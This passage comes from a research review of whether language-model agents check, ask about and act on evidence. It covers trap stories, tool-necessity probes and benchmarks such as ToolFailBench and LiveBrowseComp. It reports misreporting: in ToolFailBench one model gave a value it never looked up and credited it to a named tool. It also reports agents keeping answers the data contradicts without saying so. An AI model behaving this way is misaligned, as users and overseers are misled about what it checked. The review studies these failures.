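Evidence can also do harm because other people react to it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that announcing an outcome before people trade can leave them worse off. Suppose two farmers know that blight will destroy one of their fields, but not which one. Both want to agree to share the surviving harvest. If a forecaster announces which field is doomed before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign, and they lose the insurance both wanted.

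Sometimes looking itself removes an option. Campbell-Moore and Salow mention a quick test that destroys the only sample and so prevents a better test later. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether language-model agents notice when looking has a consequence like this.

In one of Zhang's stories, a dance troupe can perform only if someone loaded a golden dragon head onto its van on Saturday, which happens 3 times in 10, and only if the troupe goes to the right gate. It is now Sunday. The agent can travel back in time once to load the head itself and choose a gate. Before it leaves, it can read a parade notice that names the gate and look at a photo that shows whether the head was left behind. Under one rule, reading only provides information. Under the "lock" rule, anything the agent has read stays true after it travels back, so if the photo shows the head was left behind, the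 agent can no longer load it. The best plan under this rule is to read the notice, ignore the photo and load the head, which always succeeds. Looking at the photo first reduces the chance of success to 30%.

Zhang wrote 60 such stories and a program that computes the best plan for each. Half contain a trap like the photo. In 15 others, the agent needs to read a record that locks nothing important, and in the last 15 a record locks something but is worth reading anyway. Five models played each story 12 times under each version of the rules they faced, for a total of 20,520 episodes. This table shows the results for the 30 stories with traps:

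| Model | Reads the trap when reading is harmless | Reads the trap under the lock rule | Succeeds under the lock rule | Reads the trap when every record has a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 82% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 45% | 70% |
| Best plan | n/a | 0% | 91% | 0% |

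Only DeepSeek Flash almost always avoided the traps without help. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seemed to understand the rule. After a trap had locked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it. Sonnet attempted it 39% of the time, but nearly always wrote that it would fail. But the three models didn't apply the rule before reading. In one story, Haiku worked out that leaving immediately would succeed about 60% of the time and that a bad result from the record would ruin the task. It read the record anyway, which cut its chance of success to 30%.

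For the last column, every record, including the harmless ones, carried the same warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, so the warning didn't identify the trap. But it almost eliminated trap reads for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, which still read the records they needed in at least 95% of episodes. Stating the same warning once, in the rule, prevented only a third to a half of their trap reads.

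The stories are artificial, and the exact rates depend on the wording. When Zhang rephrased the lock rule, Sonnet's rate of trap reads rose to 77% and Luna's fell to 25%, but all five models still did worse than when reading was harmless. Zhang also cites Lee and colleagues (2026), who found that language models pay for checks that can't change their decision. In both experiments, the models looked when they shouldn't have, which makes it less plausible that agents skip useful checks because they carefully weigh the drawbacks of looking.

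### Limited time to think

Deciding whether to check also takes time. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat each step of a program's thinking as an action that can change what the program does but also delays it. A chess program, for instance, should stop analyzing a position when more analysis is unlikely to improve its move enough to justify the time.

This leads to a regress. If the agent should think only when thinking is worthwhile, it has to decide whether it is. That decision also takes thought, so the agent has to decide whether to make it, and so on. Russell and Wefald stop the regress by having their programs use rough estimates that are quick to compute and consider only the next step of thinking. An agent that looks only one step ahead can make mistakes, however. It would wrongly skip the two weak scripts above because each is worth nothing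 alone.

Another solution is for the shop's developers to decide in advance that the agent must query the settings table before any deletion, so it never has to calculate whether to check. When a query takes under a second, even a short deliberation about whether to run it may take longer than running it.

### Which exceptions could excuse a skipped lookup?

Most of these exceptions don't excuse the shop's agent for deleting `orders_test` without running the settings query. The query's result settles the question, so it isn't weak evidence. Risk aversion makes the query more valuable. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², an agent that couldn't look would leave the database alone and get 0. The query raises that to 0.95² × 100 = 90.25, a gain of 90.25, compared with 50 for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Under Buchak's theory, no degree of risk aversion justifies refusing a free check that settles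 the question, because looking leaves the agent at least as well off in every possible case. Imprecise credence doesn't justify skipping the query either, since the result would replace the range of probabilities with certainty.

The risk of misreading the result justifies skipping the query only if that risk is high. If the agent mistook "test" for "production", and the reverse, with probability *m*, and always acted on what it thought it had read, the query would be worth 50 − 145*m*. This is positive unless the agent misreads a one-word entry more than a third of the time.

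Side effects and urgency are better reasons to skip the query, but whether they apply depends on the server. Reading one settings entry normally changes nothing. If the query might freeze the checkout page during a sale, the agent could reasonably skip it, but it would then have to compare deleting the database without checking with waiting until the sale ended. If the disk is about to fill up and crash the shop, and deleting the database would free enough space, the delay from a slow query might outweigh the 50 the query is worth. A delay of under a second would rarely do so.

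## Do models use a tool when they need one?

To find out whether models skip checks they need, an experimenter first has to decide which checks are needed. The experimenter can take the tools away and see whether the model still answers correctly, or write tasks whose answers no model could know in advance. These methods give very different rates of skipped checks, partly because they count different things.

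### Testing a model without its tools

Models differ in which questions they need a tool to answer, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define tool necessity separately for each model. They asked each model every question ten times without tools. If all ten answers were right, they counted a tool as unnecessary for that model on that question; otherwise, they counted it as necessary. They then gave the model a tool, asked again and recorded whether the model called it.

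The experiment used four small models with 3 to 8 billion weights each, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Meta's Llama family. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, which ranged from 21 + 59 to long chains of additions and subtractions. They had a search tool for the 817 factual questions in the TruthfulQA test. The table gives each outcome as a share of all questions.

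| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% | 54.0% |
| **Factual questions** | | | | | |
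| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 60.5% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 57.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.1% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 32.8% |

The mismatch column adds up the two kinds of error. It ranges from 26.5% (Qwen3-4B) to 54.0% (Llama-3.2-3B) on arithmetic, and from 30.8% to 41.8% on factual questions. The more common error depended on both the model and the subject. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator but underused search, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse. Both Llama models underused both tools, though Llama-3.1-8B underused search only slightly.

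These are shares of all questions, so they don't show how often a model skipped a tool it needed. On arithmetic problems where the models needed the calculator, Qwen3-8B skipped it 24% of the time and the other three skipped it 70% to 75% of the time. On factual questions where they needed a search, all four skipped it 57% to 74% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of those where it didn't, so choosing problems at random would have worked better.

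The mismatch rate also counts a wasted call and a missed one as equally bad. In seven of the eight rows, the model would have had a lower mismatch rate if it had never called a tool. Qwen3-8B's rate on arithmetic, for example, would have fallen from 41.7% to 14.5%, though the model would presumably have got more sums wrong. When a mistake does much more harm than a wasted call, the "needed, not called" column matters most.

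### How reliable is a closed-book test?

Requiring ten right answers in a row is a strict standard. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries, and so of being counted as needing a tool. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of runs from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a calculator rose from 26% to 35%. The right number of runs depends on how reliable a model should be before it skips a check, which depends on the stakes.

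A closed-book test can also miss knowledge that a model has, depending on how the test is worded. In a pilot for *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, Qwen2.5-7B could reply "UNKNOWN" and did so on 104 of 107 questions. Yet it answered some of the same questions correctly after it saw an incorrect tool result.

Attaching a tool can also stop a model from giving a correct answer that it can give without the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) used questions that six models could answer without help, with 2,945 of 3,000 answers correct. With an unnecessary tool attached, the accuracy of one model, Flash-Lite, fell by 76 percentage points, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A closed-book test would show that those questions need no tool, but not how the model behaves once it has one.

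### When the tool makes the answer worse

Even if a model can't answer alone, a tool may not help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate the two by running each question three ways: with no tool, with a forced call and with the model free to choose. A model has a true need for help if its score without the tool falls below a set threshold. The true utility of the tool on that question is

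Δ = score with a forced call − score with no tool,

which can be negative. They compare these with the model's perceived need, which is whether it reports needing help, and its perceived utility, which they infer from whether it calls the tool.

In one test, models described 500 people, places, products and other entities that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. Another model split each description into claims and checked them on the web. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needed help with 350 of the entities, and searching improved its score on 44% of those. It already did well on the other 150, and searching worsened its score on 32% of them. For instance, when asked about "Sky Blue", it described the color accurately from memory. After a search, it wrote about an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues and a women's team in New Jersey, and its score fell from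 1 to 0.58.

The next table gives some of the scores for that test and three others. The percentages in brackets are the share of questions on which the model called the tool. The last column uses the better of the first two results on each question.

| Model and task | No tool | Forced call | Model's choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, describing entities | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
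| GPT-5.5, short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| GPT-5.5, multiplying 2 to 7 numbers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, describing entities | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1, describing entities | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1, squaring large numbers | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.35 (56%) | 0.66 (66%) |

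Mistral's model clearly underused its tools. It never searched for an entity, though always searching would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. It got none of the large squares right without a calculator, yet it didn't use one for 44% of them. GPT-5.5, by contrast, searched on about half of the short factual questions but did hardly better than if it had never searched. It also used a calculator for two thirds of the multiplications, although it got 99% of them right without one.

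Llama-3.2-3B did worst with a calculator. On its own, it solved 18% of a set of word problems with large numbers. When it was free to use the calculator, it called it 97% of the time and solved only 2%. A closed-book test would show that a model in this position needs help, but would wrongly imply that it should call the tool.

The hindsight column is an upper limit that no agent could reach in practice, because reaching it requires seeing both results before choosing. GPT-5.5's answers also vary from run to run, so part of its gap comes from having two attempts and keeping the better one.

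Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could keep their searches within a budget. The prompt stated the price per search, the total budget and the number of searches left. Most models searched less as the price rose but still regularly went over budget. When the prompt omitted the number of searches left, which the models could have worked out from the other information, none of them kept their searches under control.

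### The knowing-doing gap

A model that skips a tool it needs may have no internal sign of the need, or may have one and not act on it. Asking the model doesn't settle which. Before each factual question, Cheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it needed a tool. It answered "no" every time, though by the ten-run test it needed one for 228 of the 817 questions. Asking also changed what the models did next on up to 49% of questions.

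They therefore examined the models' internal activity with linear probes. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results with a constant *b*:

P(tool needed) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is the list of weights and the function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues adjusted *w* and *b* to fit the ten-run labels on 70% of the questions and tested the probe on the rest. If the probe does well on questions it wasn't fitted to, the hidden state must contain information about whether the model needs a tool. They fitted a second probe in the same way to predict whether the model would call one.

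The probes' scores run from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers of most models. It did less well on factual questions, perhaps because an obscure question may not look hard the way a long sum does. The action probe scored above 0.4 in most places on both kinds of question.

The weights of a probe also define a direction in the space of hidden states, along which its prediction rises fastest. The directions for needing a tool and for calling one should be similar if models simply call a tool whenever their hidden state indicates a need. They were partly similar in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models, but nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model settles on its next token. Cheng and colleagues found the same in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B,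 where the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones) was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

This geometry is weak evidence by itself. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Two orthogonal probes can also give related predictions if the hidden states tend to vary along both directions together.

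Following individual questions gives better evidence. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Cheng and colleagues compared whether the model needed a tool, whether the need probe predicted that it did, and whether the model used one. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, the probe had predicted the need correctly. They call this the knowing-doing gap. It appeared even where the probe was nearly certain, so it wasn't limited to borderline questions.

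They then made the models obey the probe on questions it hadn't been fitted to, forcing a call when it predicted a need and blocking one when it didn't:

| Model and questions | Mismatch before | Mismatch when obeying the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% |

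When a model always follows the probe's prediction, the remaining mismatches are the probe's own errors, which lets us put a lower limit on the knowing-doing gap. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the probe was wrong on 9.4% of questions, so its errors can account for at most 9.4 points of the original 41.6% mismatch rate. At least 77% of the mismatches (32.2 points) must therefore be cases where the probe was right and the model didn't act accordingly. The same calculation gives at least 61% for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, but only 35% and 45% for the two models on factual questions. The claim that most errors arise between recognition and action is well supported for arithmetic but less certain for facts.

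"Knowing" may also be too strong a word. The researchers fitted the need probe to the correct labels, so it may pick out information that the model's own computation never uses. They tested the action probe for this by pushing hidden states along its direction. This reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, which shows that the model uses something close to that direction when it decides. They had no such test for the need probe, because a model's output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognized a need, and they describe the need result as correlational.

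Wu and colleagues found similar information in models with up to 120 billion weights. For most models, a small network that read the final layer predicted whether the model truly needed a tool more accurately than the model's own report did. It was much less reliable at predicting whether a call would help, as expected, because that depends on what the tool returns, which the hidden state before the call can't contain.

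### Facts that no model could know

No closed-book test is needed to show that a check is necessary when the answer isn't in any model's weights, as with the settings entry at the online shop. Bronder built small puzzles of this kind. In one type, a table lists five candidates, and a candidate qualifies only if every field reads "YES". One field reads "NOT_SUPPLIED". The model is told that this means unknown, not false, and that it must not guess. It can make one tool call, which would reveal the field. It must either name a single candidate as established or answer that none is.

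A program then applies Bronder's rule, which counts an answer as an unsupported claim if the model names a candidate without calling the tool and some possible value of the missing field would change the right answer.

Bronder ran 256 such prompts twice each on Qwen3-32B. The model called the tool in 469 of the 512 responses and made an unsupported claim in 33, or 6.4%. In one of those 33, the model's reasoning included the point that the missing field could change the answer, but the model then ruled the candidate out because it couldn't confirm a "YES". Of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim, 29 did so on only one of the two attempts, so testing each prompt once would have missed many of them.

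Google's Gemma 4 31B called the tool all 512 times and never made an unsupported claim. It may have been more careful, or it may call any tool it has, whether or not it needs to. Testing it with complete tables would have distinguished these explanations, but Bronder didn't do that. Gemma also had its own prompt format and ran with sampling settings recommended for Qwen, so differences between the two models' results may not be due only to the models themselves.

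Bronder then returned to the exact point at which each of the 33 claims had occurred and continued the conversation with a tool result. There were three versions of the result, which differed by a single character:

- If it contradicted the claim, the model withdrew the claim in all 33 cases.
- If it supported the claim, the model kept the claim in all 33 cases.
- If it supplied no value, the model changed nothing in any of them.

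The prompt explained what each character meant, and Bronder varied the meanings from puzzle to puzzle so that the model couldn't just react to one letter. In these cases, the model could use the evidence once it had it. An extra turn without evidence didn't lead it to reconsider.

This suggests a simple safeguard, a program that makes the missing call whenever it detects an unsupported claim. Bronder tried it on 64 puzzles. Qwen3-32B made an unsupported claim in 21 of them. Ten of those claims were wrong, and 11 were right by luck. After the 21 extra calls, the model corrected all 10 errors and kept all 11 right answers, which raised its score from 54 to 64. But Bronder didn't measure how often the safeguard would make unnecessary calls in ordinary use.

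ToolFailBench is a broader test, with 19 models and tasks that look more like professional work. In 750 of the tasks, Soni asks the model for a specific value in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity or real estate, and the tool returns an invented value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. For instance, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the model's training data would suggest about $180.

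In these "traps", a model that answers $180 without calling the tool has skipped it, and one that answers $180 after calling it has ignored the result. Because the remembered value is always wrong, a model can't get credit for a lucky guess. Another 250 control questions come with the same tools but need none of them, such as how dollar-cost averaging works. Here are the results for six of the models:

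| Model | Skipped a required tool | Ignored its result | Called a tool on control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

The skip rate ranged from 11.8% to 28.5% across the 19 models and averaged about 19%. Skipping was more common than ignoring for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Seventeen of the models almost never called a tool on a control question. The two Llama models usually called one, but they failed to make a valid call on more than a fifth of the tasks that required one, so models that overuse tools can also underuse them.

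The models also had clear instructions. The finance prompt, for example, tells the model to call a tool for any specific value and not to answer from memory. But Soni's skip label also covers refusals and calls that never ran because the model wrote them as ordinary text, so the true rate of relying on memory is lower than the skip rate by an unknown amount. GLM-4-9B, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls. In several answers it still gave a plausible value and credited a tool by name, so a reader would have thought it had checked.

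### Asking a person

Sometimes the only way to check is to ask someone. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this in 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses to shifts. The agent gets a request and incomplete or outdated records. A simulated operator has several facts that the records lack, such as that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 today. The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan, and it knows that only its first plan counts.

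Tang and colleagues measure how much each hidden fact matters by its regret, an idea they credit to Leonard Savage. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a fact *h* holds. A plan *x* has a loss ℓ in each case, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The regret is

Δ = min over *x* of max{ℓ(*x*, if *h* doesn't hold), ℓ(*x*, if *h* holds)}.

The agent takes the plan whose worse case is least bad, and the regret is the loss in that worse case. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. In a task about a candy factory, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the regret of not knowing it is zero. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, and the regret of not knowing it is 0.093.

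Unlike the value of information, regret ignores how likely the fact is, so a question about something very improbable can have high regret and still not be worth asking. But a computer can calculate regret exactly, without anyone estimating the agent's credence.

To test whether agents ask selectively, Tang and colleagues added "twins", which are facts of the same form as the important ones but with zero regret. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's deadline is a deadline for vehicle 2 that doesn't affect the best plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn important facts and twins equally often.

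| Model | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss when given every fact | Important facts asked about | Twins asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2% | 0% |

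The models planned fairly well when they had all the facts, so most of the loss came from facts they failed to find out. They asked about important facts only slightly more often than about twins. That preference mostly vanished on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and covered 24% of the important facts and 21% of the twins.

The gap between the models narrowed as they revised their plans. After the operator had rejected up to two plans, the first three models ended with nearly equal losses of 0.42 to 0.45. GLM-5.3 Flash had asked almost nothing, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 because the rejections gave it information. In real work, a van may already have been sent to the wrong place before anyone rejects the first plan.

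The test probably makes the agents look worse than they would in an office, because the operator won't answer general questions such as "any other constraints?". A sensible planner would ask that first, and a helpful colleague would answer. In other respects, the operator is realistic, because Tang and colleagues adjusted it to behave more like the 19 people they had play the role. When those people replied to a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

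### Why these rates can't be averaged

It would be convenient to combine these results into one figure for how often models skip a check they need. But each method counts something different:

| Method | When the model needs a check | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten closed-book runs | It gets at least one answer wrong without tools. | Missed and wasted calls, as a share of all questions |
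| Runs with and without the tool | Its score without the tool is too low. | Calls made, compared with calls that would have helped |
| Missing field | The unknown value could change the right answer. | Unsupported claims, as a share of puzzles that all need a check |
| Trap tasks | The question asks for a value that the tool supplies. | Failures to make a valid call, including refusals |
| Hidden facts | Not knowing the fact could make the plan worse. | Facts asked about |

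The 54% for Llama-3.2-3B in the first experiment isn't directly comparable to the 6.4% for Qwen3-32B in the third, because the 54% includes wasted calls and its denominator includes questions that needed no tool.

The same model can behave very differently in different experiments. Llama-3.2-3B called a calculator on 28% of the arithmetic problems in Cheng and colleagues' study and on 97% to 100% of those in Wu and colleagues' study. Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator on 19% of Cheng and colleagues' problems, but it called a tool on 98% of Soni's control questions, which were written to need no tool. Bronder found unsupported claims in 21 of 64 responses in one experiment with Qwen3-32B and in 33 of 512 in another. The experiments used different prompts, tools and questions, any of which might explain the gaps. A skip rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and none of these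 figures is an estimate of how often agents skip checks in everyday work.

Applying results from small models to current ones is also risky. The evidence for a knowing-doing gap comes mainly from models with at most 8 billion weights. The newest models in these five experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, appear only in the test of asking a person. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol don't seem generally reluctant to check, since GPT-5.5 searched for half of the short factual questions and GPT-6.1 Sol asked eight questions per task. Their main weakness was choosing what to check. GPT-5.5 made many searches that didn't help, and GPT-6.1 Sol asked about many facts that couldn't change its plan while missing most of those that could.

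## When agents do look, does the evidence change their answer?

Even the right check helps an agent only if the result can change what it does. If the agent at the online shop runs the settings query on `orders_test`, the query works as a check only if reading "production" would stop the agent from deleting the database. An agent can also trust a result too much. Suppose the entry reads "test" only because an engineer copied it from an old server. If the agent has just seen new orders arrive in that database, it should doubt the entry. Researchers have found that recent agents sometimes ignore what a check shows and sometimes trust it too much.

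### Searching with an answer in mind

BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to confirm. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents find these answers by searching or search to confirm answers they already suspect. Without tools, the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once in four attempts. Across six models and four benchmarks, the average score without tools was 38.9%.

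The researchers also studied searches in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents and labels showing which documents support each answer. They traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

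The researchers call this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. They think agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess. But searching for a guess is often sensible, and it does test the guess if a bad result would make the agent drop it. The unused documents are more worrying, although a document would count as ignored even if the agent used it after four rounds.

The researchers deleted every supporting document from the library to see what agents do when nothing confirms their guesses. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or looked relevant but were misleading. The table shows how many questions each model got right at least once in four attempts.

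| Model | No search | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Agents that kept every answer they could give from memory would have averaged about 26%, whatever they found. The actual average was about three quarters lower, so simple stubbornness can't explain these results. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that misleading documents drew the agents away from correct answers. Some agents may also have searched without first making the guess they would have made without tools. The total scores can't distinguish these cases.

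Dropping a guess that a search fails to confirm can be reasonable. Suppose an agent is 40% sure of a candidate, and a search would find support 80% of the time if the candidate is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the search finds nothing, the agent's credence should fall to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%.

The agents could not have known that someone had removed the evidence. Still, an agent with no better candidate should name this one and say that it found no evidence for it.

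The researchers also wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its scores show drops from 13.8 points (DeepSeek v3.2) to 35.8 (Seed 2.0), averaging 28.6. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem harder to research.

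This comparison shows that memory contributes a lot to BrowseComp scores, but not that agents use their memory badly, because even an ideal searcher would score lower after losing useful knowledge about a quarter of the questions.

### Solutions left unopened

Agents can also overlook useful information they weren't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, and SWE-Bench Verified, where they fix bugs, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as email, it was a command whose documentation said it returned the complete solution to the task. The table shows how often two models saw the file name or command, and how often they then tried to open or run it.

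| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B saw it | GPT-OSS-120B used it | GLM-4.7 saw it | GLM-4.7 used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 0.3% |

Agents that saw the solution file and left it alone seem to have missed its relevance, rather than suspecting a trap or thinking that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning in these runs. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of these runs. Written reasoning can omit a model's real motives, but other results also suggest that the agents missed the file's relevance. When a message asked GPT-OSS-120B to reflect on what it had just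 seen, its use of the file on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%. When the task told it to run the file, it did so 95% of the time.

The file's name made little difference. In one SWE-Bench test, GPT-OSS-120B used a file called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7.0% of runs and one called `SOLUTION.md` in 8.6%.

The agents saw a file's name but didn't open the file. This is slightly different from ignoring evidence, because an agent can't tell whether a file is useful without opening it. Opening a short file takes one command and could save most of the work, so the agents skipped a check with a high expected value, just after a tool's output had shown them the file.

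### Scientific agents and contrary data

Experimental science is a harder test because the agent has to gather evidence and then revise its theory. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the hypotheses, tests, evidence and conclusions in 626 trajectories and link the steps that depended on each other. A result with no link to any later step counted as unused. Three experts reviewed 25 of the labeled trajectories and agreed with about 96% of the labels.

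Agents left evidence unused in 68% of the trajectories, never revised a hypothesis in 71%, and revised one because of contrary evidence in 26%. The models differed widely:

| Share of trajectories with at least one case | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
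| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

A trajectory counts toward the 68% if the agent leaves even one result unused, so longer trajectories are more likely to count, and the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignore. An agent that overlooks 5% of its results would leave at least one unused in 68% of trajectories with 22 results. Sonnet made the most tool calls, which may partly explain why it had both the most unused evidence and the most revisions. Never revising a hypothesis is also not a fault if the first one was right, or if the task is a routine procedure that doesn't need one. Unused evidence was more common in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%).

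Agents in the study often fail to revise a hypothesis, but Sonnet revised one after contrary evidence in more trajectories than it left a contradiction unresolved. These results support a weaker claim than the one N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the study's senior researchers, makes in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, that an agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clearly against it.

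A cleaner method is to change the data and see whether the answer changes to match. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they removed the evidence for the correct answer in one version of the data and made the evidence point to a different option in another. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

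Three Claude models averaged 95% with the original data and still averaged 83% with no data. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, but the researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". When evidence was missing, the Claude models reported that the data couldn't settle the question in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. This is partly because the agents had to choose an option and could often rule out the others.

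Reversing the evidence is more revealing because the data then support a different answer. The Claude models gave the answer the data supported in 61% of runs and kept the original one in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept the original answer, they didn't mention that the data contradicted it. A biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts a well-known fact, but she would probably mention the conflict.

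Zhang and Li then replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with the original data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyze the data, so their knowledge of the genes had probably kept them from accepting the reversed result. Few experiments isolate the effect of a prior this well, although the sample is small and hiding the names also removes other clues.

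### Believing a broken tool

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the opposite fault when they gave 14 models tools that returned false results:

- For web search, they used 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to contain a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
- For a sub-agent, a second model that reads documents for the first, they replaced a central claim in its summaries with a false one.
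- For a code executor, which runs the model's calculations, they multiplied or divided the printed numbers by a factor of up to two and sometimes reversed the sign.

The adoption rate is how often the agent repeated the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

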